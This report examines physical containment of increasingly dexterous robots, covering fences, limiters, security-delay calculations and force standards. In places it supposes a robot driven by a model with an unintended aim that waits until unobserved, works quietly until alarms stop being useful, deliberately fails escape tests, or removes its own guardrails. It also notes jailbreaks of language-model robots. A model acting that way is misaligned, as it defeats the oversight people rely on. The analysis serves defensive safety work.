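# Physical containment of robots as their manipulation abilities grow

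## What it means to contain a robot

Physical containment of a robot means keeping it within a chosen space, or within chosen limits on force and movement, by material means such as fences, bolts, mechanical stops and weak motors. Containment should hold whatever the robot tries to do, while software safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, influence what it tries. Factories have put fences around robots for more than forty years. For nearly all of that time, nobody had to consider whether the robot could open the gate, because a machine such as a welding arm repeats a fixed path and has a torch instead of a hand.

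Developers are now building robots with hands and training them to handle keys and scissors and do kitchen work. Fences have contained welding arms for decades, but that is little evidence of whether they would contain a robot with these skills.

### Agents, hands and models

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects, which includes a welding arm. An embodied agent is, more narrowly, an AI system that senses and acts on the physical world through a body, which in this report is mostly a robot with arms or hands. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe such systems as an overlap between classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and software agents such as chatbots, which can reason but have no body. They also concede that "embodied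 AI" is partly a marketing term. Most robots at work today are still classical. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of autonomous robots by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, excluded the large majority of deployed industrial robots because they follow a script or a remote human operator.

Manipulation means changing the state of objects by grasping, moving, turning, inserting or using tools on them. The OECD treats it as one of nine domains of AI capability, which also include language and vision. Dexterity is the precision, force control and adaptability with which a robot manipulates unfamiliar objects. An arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times is precise but not dexterous, because it handles nothing unfamiliar. Transfer is the roboticists' term for the ability to do a learned task with objects or in places that were not part of the training.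 One robot has turned a key in a lockbox and in a door, but Rivière and Denain found no demonstration with other locks. Transfer probably matters most for containment, since few owners will train a robot to open the latch of its own cage.

A robot foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then use to turn instructions and camera images into robot movements. Häon and Stocking (2026) describe one common method in *The case for physical AI safety*. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, and reassign the least-used entries in its vocabulary to stand for movements. They then record people steering a robot by remote control through many tasks, and train the model to produce the same movements from the camera images and task descriptions. Anthropic calls the result a vision-language-action model, meaning a pretrained policy that goes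 directly from images and an instruction to the motions of an arm.

An engineer building a fence around a scripted arm can list everything the arm will do and design for that list. If a foundation model controls the robot, a software update can give the same hands new skills overnight, so the safety assessment of a cell can go out of date without any physical change to the cell. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the policy institute RAND, describes a more extreme version of this risk, in which millions of robots might be one software update away from serving an adversary.

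### Enclosures, restraints and limiters

Containment measures come in three kinds. An enclosure is a fence, cell or room that keeps a robot inside, as a kitchen with its door closed keeps in a robot vacuum cleaner. A restraint is a device that holds a robot or part of it in place, as a steel cable holds a display laptop to a shop counter. An embedded limiter is a part of the robot itself that caps its force, speed, reach or power whatever its controller commands. The small motor in a child's electric car does this by keeping the car at walking pace however hard the child presses the pedal.

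A good deal of what manufacturers sell as a limit does not meet the condition "whatever its controller commands." ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 of the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218, has separate provisions for mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based limiting of a robot's motion. A metal block that stops a joint from turning past a certain angle is an embedded limiter, because it caps the arm's reach and no program can override it. A software limit on the same joint may be just as reliable in a factory, where the danger is a fault, but it counts as an embedded limiter here only if the model that moves the arm cannot rewrite it.

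### An ordinary robot cell

In an ordinary industrial cell, bolts hold the base of the arm to the floor, and a fence surrounds it at a distance, usually with one gate. The gate has an interlock, a device connected to the machine's controls. If someone opens the gate while the robot is running, the interlock stops it. The robot cannot run again until the gate is shut, and shutting the gate does not by itself restart it. Some gates also stay locked until the dangerous motion has ended. An emergency stop button is within the operator's reach.

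The bolts keep the arm steady at its work, and the fence keeps people away from it. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) shows why the fence is needed, recounting three accidents in which a person entered the robot's space. In 1979 Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a transfer vehicle that was still running killed him. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, jumped over a fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power, and the arm crushed him. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear some scrap metal, and the back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought safe, crushed him.

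Safety standards developed in response to accidents like these. ISO 14120, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the rules for fences and covers, and its stated purpose is to protect persons from mechanical hazards. Part 2 of ISO 10218, which ISO also revised in 2025, covers the complete cell and relies on companion standards based on measurements of the human body. One gives the distances that stop arms and legs from reaching a hazard, and another sets the position of safeguards by how fast parts of the body approach. A designer who follows these rules therefore builds a fence sized for human limbs. A slim gripper inside the fence might pass through a gap sized for a person outside it, because the calculation doesn't account for the gripper.

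Under ISO 14120, guards may also have to catch broken parts that fly off a machine, and the standard's annexes describe impact tests with a projectile and with a pendulum. But a flying part hits once, at random, whereas a robot could push repeatedly on a weak point such as a hinge.

The difference between keeping people out and keeping a robot in shows most clearly in the definition of a fixed guard. Under ISO 14120, a guard is fixed if it can be opened or removed only with tools or by destroying its fastenings. A tool here means something made for the fastener, such as a key or a wrench; a coin or a nail file does not count. This rule is sensible for factory workers, because someone in a hurry will pull off a loose panel but usually won't go and find a wrench. But the definition is the same whoever uses the wrench and whichever side of the guard they are on, so a robot that can pick up and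 use a wrench meets the condition for removing the guard.

Fixed panels have another weakness from the inside. Nothing monitors them, according to the handbook of the guard manufacturer Axelent, so workers may remove them only under a written procedure and with the machine safely stopped. Opening the cell's gate stops the robot, but unbolting a panel at the back may not.

The standards deal with a narrower situation, so it would be unfair to call any of this a flaw in them. ISO 10218-2 applies to industrial workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people allowed in are working adults. It excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. A humanoid in a home kitchen therefore falls outside it for several reasons. A "robot cell" also doesn't need walls. *Safer, clearer and more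 explicit ISO 10218 gets a makeover*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, points out that light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead, and some robots already work with no fence at all. A light curtain stops the machine when somebody breaks the beam, which protects people well but puts no physical barrier in the robot's way.

Fences are still common, particularly around robots that manipulate objects. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, observe that existing standards are meant to prevent forceful collisions, so most tasks that involve contact need a fence or something like it. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows many kinds of warehouse goods, works in a zone without humans.

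### What a barrier relies on

Every barrier works because whatever is behind it lacks something it needs to get past. It is useful to sort barriers by what is lacking. This classification is original to this report.

A concrete wall relies on the robot's lack of strength. A deep pit relies on its lack of reach, as does a power switch mounted well beyond the end of its arm. Bolts, latches, padlocks and childproof caps take very little force to open, so they rely on the robot lacking the necessary skill or tools. Other barriers rely on the robot never getting enough unobserved time to defeat them. For example, if a robot starts unbolting a panel with twenty bolts in a staffed hall, somebody will notice before it removes the last one.

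Growing dexterity directly affects barriers that rely on a robot's lack of skill or tools. Walls and pits are mostly unaffected, because dexterity doesn't make motors stronger or arms longer. Tools are the exception, since a crowbar multiplies force and a pole extends an arm. A robot that can find and use such tools gains some strength and reach.

Greater skill also shortens the time a barrier holds. Security engineers compare a barrier's delay time, which is how long it holds against someone with given skill and tools, with the response time, which is how long people or machines need, once alerted, to stop an escape. Suppose an alarm sounds when the robot begins to turn the first of the twenty bolts, and a guard needs five minutes to arrive. At a minute per bolt, the robot needs twenty minutes, so the guard arrives in time. At ten seconds per bolt, it needs three minutes and twenty seconds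 to open the same panel, so the guard arrives after the panel is open.

Real barriers combine several kinds of resistance. A mesh fence resists pushing by its strength, climbing by its height and dismantling by its bolts, and a robot that can overcome any one of these can get past it. Thickening the mesh, for example, does not stop a robot that can undo the bolts with a wrench.

### Why a robot might leave its bounds

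Much of the disagreement about containment arises because people picture different causes of harm. Häon and Stocking distinguish accidents, harmful goals instilled by a malicious person, and harmful goals that arise because the system's aims do not match human ones. In containment, these correspond to malfunction, takeover by a person, and a model pursuing an aim its makers did not intend.

A strong fence at a decent distance contains a robot whose arm swings because a sensor has failed or a joint has run past its range. Dexterity hardly matters with mechanical faults like these, because they don't make the robot try to get out. Dexterity matters more when the robot misunderstands its task. Perlo and colleagues imagine a group of robots that get stuck in a physical jam and run people over while trying to free themselves. Similarly, a robot told to clear the floor might try to open a gate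 because the bin is on the other side, and it would get through only if it were dexterous enough to work the latch.

A person who takes over a robot has their own purpose and often has information the robot lacks, such as the make of the lock or when the building is empty. This is the least speculative cause. Fortune reported in February 2026 that one man had accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuum cleaners. The possible harm was limited because vacuum cleaners have no hands. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked Roomba can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid. Perlo and colleagues also point to research in which people got robots driven by language models to bypass their safeguards by talking to them, without breaking into the software.

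The remaining cause, and the most contested, is a model that has picked up an unintended aim in training and treats the fence as an obstacle to that aim. Häon and Stocking argue that to do physical harm today, an AI system often has to persuade a human to act for it, and that capable robot bodies would remove this bottleneck. A barrier against such a system has to hold even if the system searches for its weakest point, possibly waiting until nobody is watching. Barriers that are adequate against malfunction can fail that test, so a claim that a fence works means little unless it specifies the cause.

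### What it would mean for containment to scale

Someone with enough money could surely contain one very dexterous robot, in a bank vault if necessary. The harder question is whether containment scales, meaning that its cost and effort stay affordable as the robot's abilities grow. It scales if the owner can respond to each gain in skill with a cheap, one-time change, such as moving the bolt heads to the outside of the fence. If each gain instead requires thicker walls, more cameras and more people watching them, containment eventually costs more than the robot earns.

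One drawback of containment is that it makes robots less useful. Alt and colleagues complain that fences prevent the flexible work beside people that makes advanced robots attractive, and an owner who agrees has a reason to take the fence down. Vermeer and colleagues raise another problem, warning that audits and inspections may be hard to extend to the very large number of robots they expect. An inspection regime that suits fifty robot cells could be unworkable for fifty million homes.

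There are three main views on whether containment can scale. The first is that enclosures can keep pace, because people can improve locks, walls and alarms at least as fast as robots' manipulation abilities improve. The second is that it is safer to limit the robot's body, giving it no more strength, speed or reach than its task needs. Vermeer and colleagues come close to this view. The third is that both approaches weaken as dexterity grows. Alt and colleagues suspect that a robot able to work on its own hardware could also remove its guardrails. People who hold these views disagree about how soon robots will be able to handle unfamiliar locks and fasteners, whether barriers can keep delaying robots for longer than people take to respond, whether robots can be kept from reaching their own limiters, and whether owners will keep paying for these measures.

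## The case that enclosures can keep pace

A barrier at a nuclear site only has to slow an intruder down until somebody arrives. Engineers do not try to make it unbreakable, and the International Atomic Energy Agency accepts in its handbook on physical protection that "all barriers can eventually be defeated".

If a barrier only has to delay a robot until guards arrive, the robot's growing dexterity looks manageable. The owner can respond to each gain in skill by fitting a door that takes longer to get through, detecting the attempt earlier or getting guards there faster. Nuclear engineers developed this approach for people breaking in, but the same calculation applies to a robot breaking out.

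### Detect, delay, respond

The usual model comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, and divides security into detection, delay and response. Detection requires a sensor to pick something up and a person to check the video and decide that the threat is real, so an alarm that nobody checks does not count (Sandia National Laboratories, 2024). Barriers provide the delay, and responders have to interrupt the intruder and then end the threat.

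*Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) describes physical security as "fundamentally a race". The race starts at detection, so only the delay remaining after detection helps the guards. In the earlier example, a panel with twenty bolts holds a robot for 20 minutes, and a guard is five minutes away. If the alarm sounds within the first 15 minutes, the guard arrives in time. If it sounds at 18 minutes, only two minutes of delay remain, and the guard arrives three minutes too late.

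Rivera and colleagues define the critical detection point as the last moment when an alarm is still useful. They note that a clever attacker may work quietly until that point and as fast as possible after it. A malfunctioning robot will not adjust its behavior this way, but a person who has taken over a robot might, and so might a model that treats the fence as an obstacle to its aim.

The model does not count deterrence as protection. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) reports that Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote a well-known textbook on the subject, holds that deterrence has little value in protecting an asset. Leaving deterrence out makes the model easier to apply to robots, since nobody knows whether the prospect of capture would deter one.

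### Calculating the chance of interruption

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, turned the model into a calculation simple enough for a pocket calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. A year later Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, set out the mathematics. With a single sensor, it is:

*chance of interruption = chance of detection × chance that the alarm reaches the responders × chance that the remaining delay exceeds the response time*

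The last factor needs some statistics, because neither the delay nor the response time is fixed. Guards may be next door or at the far end of the site, and the same person may take eight minutes to get through a door one day and twelve the next. Bennett and Sasser treat the two times as independent and normally distributed, so each follows a bell curve around its average. Delay minus response then follows a bell curve too. Its average is the difference between the two averages, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. The guards arrive in time whenever the difference is above zero.

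When there are several sensors, the method calculates the chance that a given sensor is the first to raise the alarm and that the guards then arrive in time. It does this for each sensor and adds up the chances.

One of Bennett and Sasser's examples shows how much depends on where the sensors are. A saboteur has to cross a fence, an open yard and two locked doors. A camera has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur in the yard, a sensor on each door has a 97% chance, and guards take 4 minutes to arrive. The chance of interruption is only 35%, because when the first door sensor trips, the saboteur needs only 3.6 more minutes to finish. Two changes raise that chance without strengthening any barrier. Improving the camera from 30% to 80% raises it to 75%, and keeping the original camera but getting the guards there in 2 minutes raises it to 91%.

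In this illustrative example with invented numbers, a robot is behind a door that takes a skilled person an average of 10 minutes to get through, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Guards take an average of 8 minutes to arrive, with a standard deviation of 2. A sensor has a 90% chance of detecting the attempt as it begins, and the alarm always reaches the guards. If the robot works at human speed and is detected, the guards arrive an average of 2 minutes before it gets through, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 minutes. Assuming a normal distribution, they arrive in time in 71% of detected attempts. Multiplying by the 90% chance of detection gives a 64% chance that they arrive in time.

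| Robot's speed | Time to get through the door (standard deviation) | Chance that delay exceeds response | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times slower than a person | 50 minutes (15) | over 99% | about 90% |
| Same as a person | 10 minutes (3) | 71% | about 64% |
| Twice as fast as a person | 5 minutes (1.5) | 12% | about 10% |

An owner can cancel a doubling of the robot's speed by doubling the delay. A door that takes a person 20 minutes to get through takes the fast robot 10, which returns the chance of interruption to 64%. Halving the response time to 4 minutes instead has the same effect, provided its spread halves too, because the chance depends only on the ratios between the times. The main reason to think that enclosures can keep pace is that the owner only has to keep the robot's time to get through the door in proportion to the response time, which doesn't require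 outthinking the robot.

Strengthening the enclosure cannot raise the chance of interruption above 90% in this example, because one attempt in ten goes unnoticed and an unnoticed robot has unlimited time. The chance is already 90% for the slow robot, so a better door would be a waste of money. A second sensor that also catches 90% of attempts would raise the limit to 99%, as long as the two fail independently. Two cameras on the same power supply might both fail at once. A robot that waits until nobody is watching could reduce detection well below 90%. At 50% detection, the robot that works at human speed faces only a 36% chance of interruption.

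### Buying delay by the minute

Owners who want twice the delay can buy it, because manufacturers already sell barriers rated by how long they resist attack with particular tools. UL 687, an American standard for burglary-resistant safes, has classes running from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6 (UL, 2009). The letters show whether the safe resists tools alone, tools and torches, or explosives as well, and the number after them is how many minutes it resists. "X6" means that testers attack the body of the safe as well as its door. For a plain TL-15, they attack only the door and front face.

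The tests are demanding. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works. Their clock runs only while a tool is on the safe, so human burglars, who have to rest and change tools, would usually need longer than the rated time. This extra margin would be smaller against a robot that never paused.

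*LPS 1175* (2024), a British standard for intruder resistance, gives each rating a letter and a number. The letter, from A to H, indicates the tool kit and the number of attackers in the test. The number is the minimum delay in minutes, which can be 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20. A door rated D10 holds for at least ten minutes against tool kit D. The older version had only eight grades, which correspond to A1, B3, C5, D10, E10, F10, G10 and H20 on the new grid. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* explains that buyers who wanted five minutes of delay therefore had to pay for resistance to tool kit C, even if they didn't need it. Since January 2019, buyers have been able to choose the tool kit and the delay separately.

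Rating tools and delay separately suits the owner of a robot, who knows which tools are in the cell. If there are only a few light ones, the owner can choose a door rated for a long delay against a modest tool kit, such as B20, without paying for one that withstands heavy power tools. When the robot gets faster, replacing a B10 door with a B20 door doubles the guaranteed delay.

Both of these standards concern people getting in, but ASTM, another standards body, has tests for prisons, which need to keep people from getting out. *Standard Test Methods for Hollow Metal Swinging Door Assemblies* covers how well a detention door can "prevent, delay, and frustrate escape", and companion standards cover hinges, glazing and the locks of sliding doors. A designer of robot enclosures could start from these tests.

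All these ratings come from tests with human attackers, so an owner would have to adjust them for robots. Rivera and colleagues list fatigue, noise, poor light and confined spaces among the things that slow human attackers down. A robot does not tire, and noise and cramped spaces may not hinder it much. But security analysts already allow for unusually capable intruders. Rivera and colleagues report that one common method is to halve the average time from tests, which allows for a robot up to twice as fast as the average tester.

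### Why strength is the easier problem

A robot could also try to force its way through a fence, but engineers can plan for this much more confidently. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 70 kg humanoid that walks into a fence at 1.5 metres per second, a normal walking pace, carries about 79 joules. Axelent's *How strong must guard fencing be?* puts the typical resistance of machine fencing at between 1,200 and 2,500 joules, at least fifteen times as much.

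ISO 14120 sets no minimum for impacts from inside. For impacts from outside, it describes a test in which a soft 90 kg body hits the guard at 1.6 metres per second, roughly like a person walking briskly into the mesh. The impact energy is 115 joules, which is low but still higher than the robot's. The test is optional because it is in an informative annex.

Some manufacturers test their fences from the inside. In Troax's *Smart Fix 2100 Joules* (2024), a 134.5 kg pendulum hit a mesh panel at 20 km/h. The panel gave 43 centimetres and the fence stayed bent, but the pendulum did not go through and no parts came off. A 70 kg robot would have to run into the fence at about 28 km/h to deliver the same energy. Troax's *QuickGuard 309 Joules* describes a test of a lighter fence with a 69.5 kg pendulum at 11 km/h. The pendulum weighed almost exactly as much as the robot in the example and moved twice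 as fast.

These figures do not cover everything a strong robot could do. A 500 kg machine moving at 2 metres per second carries 1,000 joules, which is close to the limit of some ordinary fences, and the tests did not include repeated pushing. But an engineer can look up a robot's mass, top speed and motor power before building the fence and add a safety margin, whereas there is no comparable figure for what the robot may learn to do with its hands.

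### What the owner controls

The owner of a robot knows which machine might escape and where it will start from, and can decide what is within its reach. A bank, by contrast, does not know who will attack its vault or with what tools. Operators of nuclear sites have the same difficulty, so they plan against an imagined attacker, called the design basis threat.

One precaution is to keep tools out of the cell, since a robot with bare grippers has less to work with than a burglar with even a small tool kit. Keeping them out is easy for a robot that packs boxes but harder for one that assembles machinery, because assembly requires tools. In that case, the owner can count the tools at the end of each shift or attach them to the workbench, though some materials in the cell might also serve as tools.

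The owner can also watch the robot all the time, whereas a burglar arrives unannounced, so an escape attempt can be detected very early. *Advanced Delay Technologies* (Thompson and Youchison, 2024) points out that sensors built into a barrier usually add little to its calculated effectiveness, because they trip only when the attack on the barrier is under way. In a robot cell, a light curtain a short distance inside the fence could raise the alarm before the robot touched the mesh, so all of the fence's delay would count toward the time available to respond.

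If the robot's normal work takes it close to the fence, early alarms would go off many times a day, and the people who have to check the video might stop taking them seriously. A clear strip of floor that the robot never has any reason to enter would solve this, though it would take up some space.

The response can also be much faster than a guard. Bennett and Sasser allow alternatives to a response force, provided that these delay the adversary until somebody can end the threat. For an arm powered through a cable from outside the cell, a switch that cuts the power would do. If the response takes two seconds instead of eight minutes, even the fast robot in the example has no real chance of finishing first, and the chance of interruption goes back up to 90%. A robot with a battery is harder to stop this way, because the switch has to be in its own body.

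Finally, a robot, unlike a prisoner, can be taken apart. A technician can remove its hands or battery overnight, search it for hidden objects and read its logs. The owner can also measure how long a barrier would hold by letting the robot try to get through a copy of it. Rivera and colleagues complain that security tests often have six or fewer repetitions because time and money are limited, and that testers get faster with practice, which distorts the later results. A robot could make a hundred attempts, and the owner could then restore its earlier software to erase what it had learned.

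A test like this is reliable for a robot that is merely clumsy or confused, but a model trying to get out might do badly on purpose. As a check, a skilled person could operate the same robot by remote control, which would show at least what its hands can do. The IAEA's guidance on evaluating protection systems recommends correcting any weaknesses that tests reveal and then evaluating the system again. For a robot, the natural time to repeat the tests is after every software update.

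### Sudden gains in skill

The robots in the worked example differ only in speed, but skill with tools may grow in jumps, rather than taking a robot smoothly from 50 minutes to 40 and then 30 while its owner orders a better door. A tool is useless to a robot that cannot handle it, and once the robot learns to, the time it needs to get through a door may drop to a fraction of what it was. On the grid of *LPS 1175*, the robot has moved to a different letter, and a D10 rating does not cover tool kit H. If one software update took the robot in the example from 50 minutes to 5, the chance of interruption would fall from 90% to 10% before the owner had any reason to order a new door.

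Data from real tests suggest how large such a drop could be. Rivera and colleagues analysed a route through seven barriers, whose details they withheld for security reasons. Human testers took 54 minutes on average to complete the route, and spent 38 of those minutes on a single barrier. An intruder who learned to pass that barrier almost instantly would cut the total to about 16 minutes. The original time was also very uncertain because there were few tests, and Rivera and colleagues calculated a 95% range of 38 minutes to almost four hours for the whole route.

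Security engineers deal with this by layering barriers. Thompson and Youchison recommend that each barrier require different tools and methods, so that an intruder needs more knowledge and equipment to get through them all. Biosafety laboratories also put one barrier inside another. If each layer causes roughly the same delay, a robot that suddenly masters one tool gets past one layer but still has to get through the rest.

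Layers work well against people because human expertise is narrow. Rivera and colleagues note that an expert at one task may be little better than a novice at another. This is less clearly true of a robot foundation model, which developers train on many tasks at once. If a new version is better at most kinds of manipulation, it could weaken several layers at the same time, and having different layers would then provide less protection than it seems to.

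The remaining answer is to design the enclosure for what the robot may be able to do several years from now. Thompson and Youchison found that adding security to a finished building costs significantly more and works less well than designing it in. They also suggest cheap preparations, such as laying empty conduit during construction to make new equipment easy to install later. This advice is sensible, but it raises the cost of keeping pace. An owner who expects the robot's skills to improve smoothly can strengthen the enclosure as needed, but one who fears a sudden jump has to pay in advance for protection against skills the robot may never acquire.

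### Doors, hatches and exits

A robot needs only one weak point, so an enclosure can delay it only as long as the quickest way out takes. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) lists "balanced delay" among its principles, meaning that every route should take about as long as the others. Sandia's slides list windows, utility ports, roofs and floors as things to consider, along with walls and doors. In the worked example, adding a 2-minute hatch to a cell with a 10-minute door would reduce the chance of interruption from 64% to almost nothing.

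Robot cells tend to have more openings than vaults, because parts have to come in, products have to go out, and cables and air lines usually pass through. Strengthening all these openings costs more than strengthening a wall, and some of them have to stay open while the robot works.

Human safety creates a further difficulty. Rivera and colleagues mention that some barriers are easier to pass in one direction than the other, such as an emergency exit with a crash bar. Someone trapped in a cell with a moving robot needs to get out quickly and without a key, so the door has to open easily from the inside, where the robot is. An owner could make the exit work only when the robot's power is off, but would then have to be certain that the exit always worked in an emergency.

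The problem is smaller for cells that people rarely need to enter. Thompson and Youchison suggest closing off such areas of a reactor with concrete blocks that only heavy machinery can move, or with vault doors that would be too cumbersome for everyday use. Such barriers might suit a robot that runs for weeks without attention, but not a warehouse robot that receives goods through the same door all day.

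### Stopping the robot

EASI gives the chance that guards arrive in time, and Bennett and Sasser assume that the guards can then at least delay the adversary. Rivera and colleagues calculate the effectiveness of the whole system by multiplying the chance of interruption by the chance that the responders neutralise the adversary, meaning that it no longer poses a threat. If guards stop the robot four times out of five, the 64% chance of interruption in the worked example becomes a system effectiveness of 51%.

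Much of a guard's usual equipment would be of little use against a robot. Thompson and Youchison find pepper balls, rubber bullets and electroshock weapons generally ineffective except for crowd control or against unprepared people. Most of these work by causing pain, which a robot doesn't feel. Smoke is more promising. They recommend it against tasks that depend on sight, and a robot that works from camera images could hardly find a latch in thick smoke. Guards would still need a way to switch the robot off from beyond the reach of its arms.

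The distance responders must travel may be the greater obstacle. Thompson and Youchison considered whether reactors could save money by relying on off-site responders, and concluded that the extra delay needed might cost too much. Suppose that help takes 30 minutes to arrive instead of 8, with everything else in the same proportion as in the worked example. To keep a 64% chance of interrupting a robot that works at human speed, the owner would need a barrier that holds for about 38 minutes. The highest delay rating in *LPS 1175* is 20 minutes, so this would take at least two top-rated doors, one behind the other, and equally strong walls around them. A factory with guards on duty can avoid this expense because they respond quickly. A household with a humanoid robot has no guards, and few families would accept two security doors inside their home.

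## The case for limiting the robot's body

A family with a humanoid robot has no guards, but it could buy a robot that is too weak, slow or simple to do much harm. Limits built into the robot's body still apply when somebody leaves a gate open or sells the robot to a new owner. They also apply regardless of why the robot becomes dangerous, since neither a hijacker nor a model with an unintended aim can make a motor exceed its maximum torque.

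### Least functionality

Vermeer and colleagues give the clearest policy statement of this view in their RAND paper. They start from the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, under which a computer should have only the functions its job requires, so an intruder who takes it over can do less with it. They propose that designers give robots the minimum capability needed for each use, and that regulators ask manufacturers to justify adding more.

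A housekeeping robot could move slowly enough that bumping into someone does little damage, and an elder-care robot could have a weak grip and a limited range of motion so that it does not pinch people while lifting them. Designers would leave out joints and sensors that the task does not need, as well as hands if the task involves no manipulation.

Other measures would limit the robot's computing and communication. The robot would carry only enough processing power for its own functions, making it less useful to someone who wants to run a much more capable model on it. It would accept software updates only while at rest and wired to an authorized charging station. It would receive only authorized wireless signals, including encrypted messages from human controllers and commands to keep away from a place or shut down safely.

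A shutdown receiver counts as an embedded limiter only if it acts directly on the motors' power. If it passes the signal to the robot's main software, whoever controls the software can ignore the signal.

### Stops, currents and circuits

The simplest limiter is a mechanical stop on a joint. If the upper and lower parts of an arm are each 0.4 metres long, the arm reaches 0.8 metres when fully straight. A stop that keeps the elbow from opening past a right angle cuts the reach to 0.57 metres.

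Designers can limit a robot's force by limiting the electric current to its motors, because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current. If a motor produces 0.1 newton-metres per amp and the drive can supply at most 10 amps, the motor's torque cannot exceed 1 newton-metre. A 50:1 gearbox turns that into 50 newton-metres at the joint, ignoring friction. A small drive that cannot supply more current is more dependable than a large drive set to a low limit, because someone could change the setting.

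The force that a torque limit allows, however, depends on the arm's posture. With the elbow of the same arm at a right angle, 50 newton-metres at the elbow lets the hand push directly away from the shoulder with about 180 newtons. With the elbow 10 degrees short of straight, the same torque gives about 1,400 newtons, for the same reason that people straighten their arms to push a stalled car. The mechanical stop would prevent this posture, so the two limiters work better together. Speed also needs a limit, because a fast arm can hit hard even if its motors are weak.

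Limiters can also switch the motors off. A motor drive turns a motor by switching current through its windings in a timed pattern. A separate circuit, called safe torque off, blocks this switching, so the motor produces no torque whatever the drive's processor commands. On an industrial arm, brakes then usually hold the joints in place. Some machines also disconnect the power supply with contactors, which are heavy-duty switches.

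Engineers can calculate how reliable such a switch is. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) cites a Siemens reference design with two monitored contactors. Its calculated chance of a dangerous failure is 1.45 in a billion per hour, or about one failure in 79,000 years of continuous running. The figure covers components that wear out or break, but not a person or a robot bypassing the switch.

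Manufacturers add an independent safety controller to trigger the switch, because that should not be left to the computer that runs the robot's model. The controller is a simple industrial computer that compares the robot's measured speed and position with fixed limits and stops the robot when it exceeds them. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes one inside Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid, that intervenes if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The safety controller works without interpreting the model's plan, so developers can keep it unchanged when they replace the model with a more capable one.

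### Filtering commands

Stopping the robot at every violation would make it tiresome to use. A gentler method is a runtime filter, which alters the model's unsafe commands before they reach the motors. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, recommends checks of this kind alongside hardware safeguards and names control barrier functions as one way to bound what a robot can do.

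A control barrier function, usually written *h*, measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

*dh/dt ≥ −α × h*

where *dh/dt* is the rate at which the margin changes and *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. In words, the margin may shrink no faster than *α* times the margin that remains. As the robot nears the boundary, the permitted approach speed falls to zero, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there.

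Suppose a robot's hand must stay at least 0.2 metres from a person, and its approach speed is limited to *α* times the margin, which is the distance minus 0.2 metres. If *α* is 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away, and at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.3 metres away. At 0.2 metres it may not approach at all. If the model commands an approach at 1 metre per second from 0.5 metres away, a typical filter substitutes the closest permitted command, which cuts the approach to 0.6 metres per second and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

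The person's own movement also reduces the margin. If someone half a metre away walks toward the hand at 1 metre per second, the hand has to retreat at 0.4 metres per second to keep the closing speed within the permitted 0.6. If the robot can't retreat that fast, no command satisfies the condition and the guarantee fails. It also fails if the sensors misjudge the distance. With a delay of a tenth of a second, a hand moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 6 centimetres before the filter reacts, so a designer has to widen the margin to allow for that.

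For containment, the harder problem is choosing what the filter should measure. A formula for the robot's distance from a person is easy to write, but it is much harder to write one that distinguishes tightening a bolt on a product from loosening a bolt on the fence, because the motions are nearly the same. A designer could forbid the hand from coming near the fence, but that only works where the fence is in a known place. The filter is also software, so it has to run on a computer that the model cannot modify.

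### What a force limit leaves possible

Robots that work beside people without a fence already have to meet limits on contact force. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the new edition made the method for limiting force a requirement, while the table of thresholds for 29 regions of the body is in an informative annex. The thresholds are for pain, and Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people to find the force or pressure at which it begins.

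The limit for hands and fingers is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object, according to the body-model table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). This limit applies when the robot traps a hand against something. More force is allowed in a brief knock, and *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies a limit of 280 newtons for the first half-second of contact and 140 after that. Robots can meet these limits in practice. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports an average force of 98 newtons across 60 contacts by an arm moving at 0.4 metres per second.

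A robot that obeys the force limit can still undo many bolts with a wrench, because the torque on a bolt is the force on the wrench multiplied by the wrench's length. A bolt that needs 10 newton-metres takes only 50 newtons on a wrench 0.2 metres long, about a third of the permitted force, and a longer wrench would need less.

| Length of wrench | Torque from 50 newtons | Torque from 140 newtons |
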